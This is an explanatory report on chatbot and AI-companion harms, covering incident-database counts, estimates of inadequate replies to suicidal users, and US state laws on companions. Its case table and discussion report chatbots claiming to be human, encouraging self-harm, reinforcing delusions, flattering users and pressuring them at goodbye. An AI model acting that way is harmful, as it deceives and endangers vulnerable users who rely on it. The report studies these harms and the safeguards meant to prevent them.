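Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The editors accept any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system, so an entry doesn't mean that anyone has established what happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that uses language models to select relevant news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents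 in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a death, the lawsuit and the settlement could be counted as three incidents.

Even a database without duplicates would be hard to interpret, because the number of entries depends on three things at once:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded

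Suppose chatbot use triples, each conversation becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report a case. The database would then contain three times as many incidents (3 × ½ × 2), even though chatbots had become safer.

Databases probably record only a small share of cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters: someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, keep a record and tell somebody, and then the database has to pick up the story and accept it. If half the cases that reached each of these six filters got through, only one in 64 would be recorded.

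This share also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting is much the larger problem. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) warn in *From Incidents to Insights* that such databases typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur.

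The same caution applies to the largest collection of incidents involving children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 incidents from three databases, covering AI of every kind. They coded 79 as addiction or compulsive use and 69 as self-harm. In 146 cases (11 percent), including Sewell Setzer's, they judged the main failure to be overreliance or a misleadingly human-like design. But the two annotators agreed only moderately about the type of failure, and the researchers treat those results as provisional. They also say the counts reflect what gets reported, not how often children are harmed.

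### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

Companies can search conversations that never reach a journalist. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of three problems:

- 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
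- 0.15 percent show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so 0.15 percent is almost 1.3 million people a week and 0.07 percent is about 600,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve. It has to accept some false alarms for its software to find a useful share of the real cases. When a problem is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for many of the people flagged. If one user in 1,000 were planning suicide, and the software found them all but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the people it flagged would be false alarms. The software will also miss people who say nothing explicit.

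The figures describe the people who use ChatGPT and don't measure its effect on them. Some may have been suicidal for years, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring emotional overreliance, since OpenAI was looking for people attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Nguyen and colleagues found a possible warning sign in a far larger share of donated companion-app conversations, but they counted much milder behaviour.

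### An estimate for conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues, including AI Incident Database founder Sean McGregor, combined OpenAI's figures with other public data to separate the amount of use from the risk per use. They considered only conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

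The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six were about individual people. Three were safety tests, and three were broader stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers' software counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in the 12 entries, nearly all of them from two of the broader stories.

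The number of matching entries in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold, from eight for 2024 to 77 for 2025. But after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The databases could give only a minimum, so the researchers based their main estimate on chatbot use. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week from ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic to chatbots. This estimate rose from about 34 million people in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15 percent of these people had a relevant conversation each week, which gives about 51,000 people at the start and 365,000 at the end. That comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

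The last step was to estimate how often the chatbot replied badly. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, the researchers inferred a failure rate of about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. The totals were:

2024: 4 million conversations × 60 percent ≈ 2.4 million inadequate responses

2025: 12 million conversations × 33 percent ≈ 4 million inadequate responses

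The risk per conversation fell by almost half while the total rose by about two-thirds, because use grew faster than the chatbots improved.

The yearly totals don't show how sharply the estimates fell during 2025. The 33 percent is an average for a year in which the assumed rate fell from 60 percent to 8 percent. On the same assumptions, chatbots would have given about 29,000 inadequate responses a week in December 2025, slightly fewer than the 31,000 a week in January 2024, even though seven times as many people were using them. The total for 2025 is higher because of the months before August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

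### How far to trust the estimate

The biggest assumption is that OpenAI's 0.15 percent applies to every chatbot in every week of both years. OpenAI published that figure once, in October 2025, and only for ChatGPT. Character.AI is popular with teenagers and built around emotional role play, so its users may well be in crisis more often. The calculation also counts only one relevant conversation per person per week.

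An error in the 0.15 percent figure would affect the totals much more than the trend. If the true share were twice as high in both years, both totals would double and the failure rates would stay the same. Those rates come from tests on difficult conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to handle them badly, and OpenAI says the rates don't represent normal traffic. The estimate therefore probably overstates how often ChatGPT failed. Other companies' chatbots may have failed more often, which would raise the true total.

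The researchers express medium confidence in their result. They say the number of inadequate responses could be anywhere from half to double their estimate, or 1.2 to 4.8 million in 2024 and 2 to 8 million in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the increase isn't certain. When they ran the calculation many times with values drawn from such ranges, use rose and harm per use fell in 58.6 percent of the results. Both rose in 9.8 percent, and the remaining 31.6 percent fitted no clear pattern.

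The 4 million are conversations in which the chatbot's response was inadequate, whether or not the user came to harm afterwards. A conversation in which the chatbot urged someone to die counts the same as one in which it sympathised but never tried to change the person's mind. The line between adequate and inadequate is also uncertain, because clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

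Newer tests suggest that the risk per conversation has continued to fall, at least for general-purpose chatbots. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The recent models almost never endorsed suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o and other older models. Many of the simulated users were difficult cases, so these aren't rates for real conversations either. Transluce tested models from the large developers, so its results provide little evidence about companion apps that use different models and instructions for their characters.

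The 0.15 percent figure for people in crisis is harder to update. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes better handling of danger that builds up over time but gives no new figure.

### The cases side by side

Nobody has attempted this kind of estimate for most other harms. The individual cases can show which circumstances recur, but not how common the harms are.

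| Who was harmed | Product | What the chatbot or company did | Earlier vulnerability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, imprisoned; nobody was injured | Replika (companion app) | Praised his plan to kill the Queen, but also told him to live | Isolation, existing plan, psychosis | Messages recorded; plan's age and psychosis found |
| "Pierre", Belgian father in his thirties | Chai (companion app) | Promised paradise together and asked if he still wanted to join it | Obsessive climate anxiety, withdrawal from family | Extracts recorded; effect alleged |
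| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI (companion app) | Took part in sexual role play and asked him to "come home" | Diagnosed anxiety and mood disorder | Messages recorded; effect alleged |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT (general-purpose) | Gave information on methods and discouraged him from telling his family | Earlier suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI | Alleged, with chat logs |
| Suzanne Adams, 83, killed by her son | ChatGPT | Supported her son's belief in a plot against him | Her son's alcoholism and suicide attempts | Messages recorded; effect alleged |
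| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Gemini (general-purpose) | Posed as his wife and sent him on a violent mission | Divorce | Alleged |
| London psychiatric patient in his thirties | ChatGPT | Discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic | Recent drug use, lack of sleep | Messages recorded |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, 76 | Meta persona | Said it was a real woman and gave him an address | Stroke, confusion | Messages recorded |
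| Drew Crecente, bereaved father | Character.AI | Hosted a persona of his murdered daughter | None needed | Persona recorded; distress from his own account |
| University professor | CrushOn.ai, JanitorAI | Gave strangers her address through personas her stalker had made | None needed | Found |
| Children able to use Replika in Italy | Replika | Had no effective age check | Age | Found, but no injured child identified |
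| People whose companion messages leaked | Muah.AI and two smaller apps | Failed to secure the data | None needed | Leaks recorded; further harm mostly unknown |
| People attached to a companion that changed or closed | Replika, Soulmate, ChatGPT | Altered or withdrew it | Strong attachment | Distress measured |

Eight of these cases concern what a chatbot wrote to one particular person, and each person was already in difficulty, with the possible exception of Mathias Habib, whose family says he had no history of mental illness. But reporters and defence lawyers look for earlier problems after a death, and a great many people have had a divorce, a diagnosis or a bereavement. To know how much such a history raises the risk, researchers would need to know how many unharmed users have one too.

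Five of the eight conversations involved romance. Adam Raine, Adams's son and the London patient had no romantic relationship with ChatGPT, so a ban on romantic role play would not have helped them. Only three of the eight people were using a companion app, so the danger extended beyond those apps.

Several of these cases involve secrecy. Sewell's therapist didn't know about Character.AI, and Wongbandue refused to tell his wife who he was going to meet. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents discovered the conversations five months after her death. People also hid suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed.

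Most of these conversations went on for weeks or months. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. Harm can also follow a short exchange, such as Wongbandue's with Billie.

In several cases the same chatbot gave both helpful and harmful replies. Replika told Chail to live, ChatGPT told the London patient to sleep, and OpenAI and Google both say that their chatbots referred users to crisis services many times. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce found chatbots increasingly combining the two kinds of behaviour in a single reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support and then help write a farewell note. A company that reports how often its chatbot displays a hotline number is therefore leaving out the harmful replies, which matter just as much.

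Chatbots also often agreed with their users, but that doesn't explain all the harm. Billie's most dangerous message was a false claim about what it was, and Gemini allegedly invented Gavalas's mission. In the last five rows of the table, the harm came mainly from a company's actions or from other people's use of a chatbot. Most of the people harmed in those cases didn't have to be vulnerable to be affected.

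### Dramatic harms and quiet ones

Anyone who learned about AI companions only from such cases would think that most of the harms are deaths. Jiao and colleagues say that incident reporting favours acute events that make clear news stories and could lead to legal action. This makes deaths look like a larger share of the harm than they are, but it doesn't mean that the number of deaths is exaggerated. Deaths can also be missed, as Rottenberg's easily could have been if nobody had found the conversations on her computer.

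For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues collected 18 cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The numbers are equal by design, so they don't suggest that chatbots contribute to homicide as often as to addiction. The researchers write that AI "demonstrably contributed" to all 18 outcomes. No court is known to have reached that conclusion about any of the deaths in the table.

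American cases are over-represented as well. Seven of the ten individuals in the table lived in the United States. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9 percent of the incidents in another database, AIAAIC, were in the United States and 6.5 percent in Britain. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. American families can sue, their lawyers publish the complaints, and English-language media repeat them. A case of harm to one of the Chinese mourners whom Li and Lan interviewed would have had little chance of reaching any of these databases.

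Slow harms are missing because two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, a limit that *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out. A teenager who sees friends a little less each month never has an incident to report. Yet the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks suggests that ordinary use can make people slightly lonelier. That effect would be trivial for most people. Across hundreds of millions of users, it could add up to more unhappiness than all the cases in the table, although nobody knows whether it does.

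Harms to older people may also be overlooked, since politicians and companies have concentrated on children. In simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, models tended to respond worse to elderly users. A language model graded those replies without seeing the earlier conversation, so the result is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that real older people get worse replies.

Benefits also go unrecorded, since no incident database has an entry for the 30 students who said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, or for a widower who started seeing friends again. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis would subtract any harm that chatbots prevent. Their estimate doesn't do this, so it can't show whether people in crisis would be better off without chatbots.

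Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead of incident reports for harms this private. But the companies' knowledge is also limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing content and could not keep up.

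## Safeguards matched to the recorded harms

Companies and legislatures have added safeguards to AI companions faster than researchers have tested them, so any order of priority has to depend mostly on the harms themselves. The relevant factors are how severe a harm is, how often it probably happens, how strong the evidence for it is, and whether the safeguard would address how the harm came about in the recorded cases. The last factor is easy to overlook, but an age check, for example, can't protect a confused 76-year-old man from a chatbot that tells him it is a woman.

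### Crisis response compared with a ban on griefbots

Scoring each of the four from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplying the scores gives a rough ranking:

priority = severity × frequency × evidence × fit with the mechanism

Crisis response means noticing that a user may be in danger and replying in a way that reduces the danger. The harm can be death (3). OpenAI's figures suggest that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning (3). Chat logs show dangerous replies, but the effect of those replies on users is mostly alleged (2). Better crisis responses would address the dangerous replies directly, but Adam Raine died even though, by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times (2).

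A ban on griefbots would address prolonged grief, which is serious but usually not fatal (2). Few people seem to use griefbots, and nobody has documented a mourner trapped by one (1). The ban would remove dedicated services, but most of the Chinese mourners Li and Lan interviewed had used a general-purpose chatbot (2).

Requiring companies to warn users before closing a companion is a useful comparison. The usual harm is distress (1), closures and major changes happen fairly often (2), studies have measured the distress (3), and a warning makes the loss easier to bear but doesn't prevent it (2).

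| Measure | Severity | Frequency | Evidence | Fit | Score | Score if missing information counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 36 |
| Warning before a closure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Ban on griefbots | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The last column accounts for the possibility that some harms go unrecorded. Two of the griefbot ban's low scores are due to missing information. Nobody has counted the users, and few doctors would ask a mourner about a chatbot. Raising both scores to 2 puts the ban above the warning but still well below crisis response.

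Giving more weight to rare disasters changes the order elsewhere in the ranking. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human scores 18 (3 × 1 × 2 × 3), and a rule against pressuring users when they say goodbye scores 27 (1 × 3 × 3 × 3). If a death counts as 9 instead of 3, the first rule scores 54 and ranks above the second.

These scores are judgements, and someone else could reasonably set any of them a point higher or lower. They also leave out what users would lose under each measure. A ban on griefbots would take them away from mourners who say they help, while users would lose nothing from a week's warning.

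### The laws on companions

Two state laws on AI companions are in force in December 2026. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*), and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026 (Olshan, *Looking ahead to 2026*). Both protect adults as well as children. New York's attorney general enforces that state's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

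SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, except bots used only for purposes such as customer service. It probably covers ChatGPT. New York's definition is narrower. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), in AGORA's copy, covers only chatbots that ask unprompted emotional questions, and exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI or Google could argue that New York's law doesn't apply to their general-purpose chatbots, which were involved in several of the gravest cases.

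Two stricter laws protect only minors and start in 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's in September 2026, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Most duties under the law, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, begin on 1 July. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in October, and it takes effect on 1 January. It bans twelve categories of chatbot feature for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). It also lets a court order a company to shut down its chatbot or destroy data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

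| Safeguard | California SB 243, in force | New York companion law, in force | Laws for minors, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Published protocol with referrals | Detection and referrals | California adds parental notice or direct helpline access |
| Age checks | None | None | Both states |
| Sexual or romantic chat with minors | Limits on explicit images and on directly urging sexual conduct | None | Both states restrict sexual content and simulated relationships |
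| Claiming to be human | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Covered only by the reminders | Both states restrict it |
| Reminders that it is AI | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggested break | At the start, then every three hours | California requires periodic notices |
| Less relationship-seeking | None | None | Both states limit flattery and emotional appeals |
| No pressure at goodbye | None | None | California bars discouraging breaks |
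| Warning and export before a closure | None | None | None |
| Less use of stored conversations | None | None | Both states limit it |
| Consent to imitate real people | None | None | None |

### Detecting a crisis over a whole conversation

Most safety tests grade a single reply or a short scripted exchange. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses how people deteriorate. The paper, whose authors include several psychiatrists, points out that someone can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and think about little except the chatbot, even if it never writes anything overtly unsafe. The paper calls for tests that track when a chatbot first confirms a delusion, how often it does so again, and whether it keeps offering help.

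Developers can improve how models behave in long conversations. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI test with exchanges of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. The test is good evidence about the model's replies, but it doesn't show that any user was safer.

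Software can also look for patterns in what users write. Nguyen and colleagues found that open models could satisfactorily detect 12 of their 14 behaviours related to overreliance. The models missed all six instances of the other two, which were users saying they had less need for other people and struggling to stop. These two behaviours were the rarest, but they are among the clearest warning signs.

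One in five messages in the test sets contained the behaviour, far more than in ordinary conversations. A larger share of the flags would therefore be false alarms in real use than in the tests, as with OpenAI's searches for users in crisis.

A company could reduce this problem by responding to repeated signs instead of single messages, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. In their data, five conversations contained 60.7 percent of the flagged messages. The chatbot might only become less agreeable after a first sign, but if the pattern persists, it could suggest talking to a particular friend or offer a human counsellor.

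Ending the conversation abruptly may be the wrong response. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a psychotherapist walking out when the subject gets difficult. They cite evidence that people who leave therapy early tend to do worse and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt help, though they accept that neither proves that a chatbot's refusal is harmful. They also warn that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript, because some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

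The laws in force require much less than this. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and a referral to a crisis service. California's SB 243 requires a similar protocol, and from July 2027 companies must report how many referrals they made. A rising number could mean better detection, more users in crisis or more false alarms, and the count won't show what the chatbot wrote after a referral. SB 243 does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filters won't be enough.

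Lecher writes that Adam's Law will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The bill text published by CalMatters (2026) is less strict. If the threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. Allowing this choice makes sense because some children are in danger from their parents, but it means a company could comply without any adult in the family finding out.

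New York's law for minors may even hinder detection. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans chatbots from using information about a child's health or personal life that comes from an earlier session or is more than 12 hours old. Read literally, the law would stop a chatbot from taking into account on Tuesday that a child had talked about suicide on Monday. California also turns memory off by default for minors but exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

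### Age checks and Character.AI's ban for minors

The case for keeping sexual role play away from children is strong, because messages from Sewell Setzer's account record it and a company can prevent it without solving the harder problem of what causes a suicide. SB 243 does little to stop such role play. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but written role play like Sewell's might involve neither. The requirement also applies only if the company knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

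Adam's Law removes that incentive. A company must either determine users' ages, partly from signals that phones and app stores provide, or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. New York will accept a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies there must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. They must delete the information right after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

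In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. The ban depends on how well the company can recognise minors. Age checks can fail, as Replika's did when Italy's regulator got around them, and Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's don't work.

No published study appears to have measured what the ban did to teenagers' health, friendships or use of other chatbots. Some users found the loss very distressing, but their posts can't show whether they were better or worse off a few months later. Many teenagers probably had an alternative, since most in the US were already using ChatGPT. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost open-ended chat, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. The ban is a reasonable precaution against sexual role play on one app, but without such a study nobody can say that it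 has reduced self-harm.

Adam's Law is milder. By default, minors can chat for an hour at a time and two hours a day, and a parent can change both limits. Claypool cites average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes, so the daily limit would mainly affect heavier users, such as the 13-year-old who stayed up for five hours at night. Little research supports the exact number of hours.

Business groups object that the rules for minors go too far. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues that New York's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. The council has a point about the wording, which forbids outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional" human character and would seem to stop a history class from interviewing a simulated Abraham Lincoln. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a California bill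 for imposing "such broad restrictions", as he wrote in a message reproduced by the California Legislature. A later bill, Adam's Law, passed the state Senate 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Adam's Law bars chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be human, but it doesn't ban fictional characters as such.

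### Honest answers and repeated reminders

In Thongbue Wongbandue's case, a chatbot claimed to be a person. Requiring chatbots to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether they are human would have directly addressed this. Morrin and colleagues mention another such death, in April 2025, when a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder died in what they call "suicide by cop". ChatGPT had claimed to be a woman killed by OpenAI and told him, "You should be angry." His illness makes it hard to know whether a truthful answer would have changed his mind, but the false claim gave him a reason for revenge.

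The rule would inconvenience users only slightly. People who enjoy role play may not want the chatbot to break character, and it can't always tell a sincere question from a line in a story. When in doubt, it could step out of character for one sentence and then carry on. But neither law in force explicitly forbids the false answer. SB 243 requires a company to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled, and Meta could argue that the notice at the top of Billie's chat was enough. The explicit bans that begin in 2027 will not protect adults.

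Repeated reminders that a companion is AI are a much weaker safeguard. Wongbandue's whole conversation was about a thousand words long, so a reminder every three hours might never have appeared. With average use as high as 93 minutes a day, many Character.AI users wouldn't see one either. Many attached users also already know they are talking to software. Soulmate's users knew and grieved anyway, and Google says that Gemini told Jonathan Gavalas it was AI.

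These notices might also upset people. In eight of the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, users became distressed when the companion failed to keep to its role. One user, angry at Replika's clumsy question in reply to news of a spouse's infidelity, told it to "pretend [to be] human for once". This is only indirect evidence because the user wasn't reacting to a legal notice, but a notice that arrives just as someone describes a betrayal could have a similar effect. Morrin and colleagues warn that people may stop using a chatbot if its safety messages interrupt them too often.

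A notice at the start is easy to provide and worth keeping. Limiting the length of conversations may work better than suggesting breaks. After the Bing chatbot disparaged Kevin Roose's marriage, Microsoft temporarily capped conversation length because longer conversations were more likely to go wrong. A cap also gives a sleepless user a reason to go to bed, though it could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

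### Warmth and goodbyes

Developers can make a chatbot less relationship-seeking by training it differently, steering it, or rewriting its persona. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, who used steering, colder versions left people less attached but no healthier on average. The likely benefit for most adults is small, and people who enjoy a warm companion would lose something they value. Developers would do better to target sycophancy, which came with warmth in that trial and appears in the cases of delusion. An affectionate companion can still question a delusional belief, such as the belief that a vodka bottle is part of a murder plot.

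The laws for minors go further. California's law bars flattery "disproportionate to the context", claims of a special understanding of the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. New York's law bars flattery of any kind and unprompted questions about a child's feelings. Inspectors will find these rules hard to apply, because the same words can be fair praise for a good essay and flattery for a bad one. A ban on unprompted questions could also stop a chatbot from asking a child who seems frightened what is wrong.

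A rule against pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye is easier to enforce, since an inspector can say goodbye to a companion 200 times and count the replies that apply pressure, much as De Freitas and his co-authors did. The wellness app Flourish already met that standard. Under such a rule, users lose almost nothing, and the company loses about a minute of their attention. Adam's Law bars companions from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. Neither state's companion laws give adults equivalent protection.

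### Closures, stored conversations and imitation

Before closing or drastically changing a companion, a company could give users a few weeks' notice and let them download its persona and their conversations. Soulmate's users had about a week's notice and used it to rebuild their companions elsewhere. The evidence that notice reduces grief comes partly from an experiment. Giving notice and offering downloads costs little, although a company that has run out of money may not be able to keep its servers running. An exported file is also another copy of intimate messages that someone could steal or find.

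The way a companion leaves may matter too. Knox and colleagues give the example of the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet that died when children neglected it, which upset them. Some well-kept Tamagotchis found a partner and moved away instead. The researchers suggest that a similar happy ending might reduce distress when a relationship with a companion ends. Nobody seems to have tested this with adults, some of whom might find it insulting.

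Storing fewer conversations is the most direct protection against leaks, because hackers can't steal what a company has deleted. A companion with less stored history will remember less, but saved notes had little effect on attachment or well-being in the Oxford trial, so some users might not lose much, though long-term users probably would. Adam's Law prohibits selling children's personal information gathered through a companion. It also requires companies to keep records for at least three years of conversations that indicate serious self-harm. A grieving family may need those records, but they are also among the most damaging if leaked.

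Requiring consent would help people hurt by chatbots they never used, such as Drew Crecente and the professor whom James Florence harassed. A platform could require permission before anyone publishes a persona of a private person, and remove the persona quickly if that person or a relative complains. Character.AI's blocklist did not stop users from imitating Sewell Setzer, so checking names after the fact isn't enough. Applying the rule only to personas that others can use would leave Joshua Barbeau free to talk to his simulation of Jessica Pereira in private. The rule would also need exceptions for satire and historical figures.

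### Privacy, free expression and adults who value their companions

Crisis detection and age checks both require companies to learn more about users. People who confide in a chatbot because nobody else will know may stop if they expect it to alert someone. Companies can limit the intrusion by running detectors on computers they control and sending no conversations to outside AI companies, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Detection can also change the chatbot's next reply without showing the conversation to an employee. Privacy and safety still conflict in the rare cases where only a human could help, and users should know in advance when a company will contact someone.

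Free-speech groups worry instead that laws will restrict what people can read and discuss. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Newsom that the social media law he signed alongside Adam's Law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences", Lecher reports. A similar objection applies to some chatbot rules. New York's ban on outputs framed as a chatbot's personal opinions restricts expression directly, and a court may well strike it down. Rules that require a company to keep a crisis protocol, disclose that its product is software or warn users before a closure leave people free to discuss almost anything.

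Adults who love their companions can fairly ask why they should lose them because of harm to others. Claypool thinks companions are too risky as substitutes for human relationships, especially for young people, but accepts that studies showing benefits "should not be dismissed outright". Requiring companions to respond to crises, answer honestly and let users leave without pressure would keep nearly all of an adult's relationship with a companion intact. A ban on romance would take away more of it, and several of the most serious cases involved no romance.

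Respecting what adults want also takes more than giving them what they ask for at the time. Knox and colleagues compare some companion designs to offering a cigarette to a person who wants one now but also wants to quit. A company could let users set their own limits in advance, such as no conversations after midnight, and make those limits slow to undo. Users could still choose to talk all night, but they would have to decide earlier in the day.
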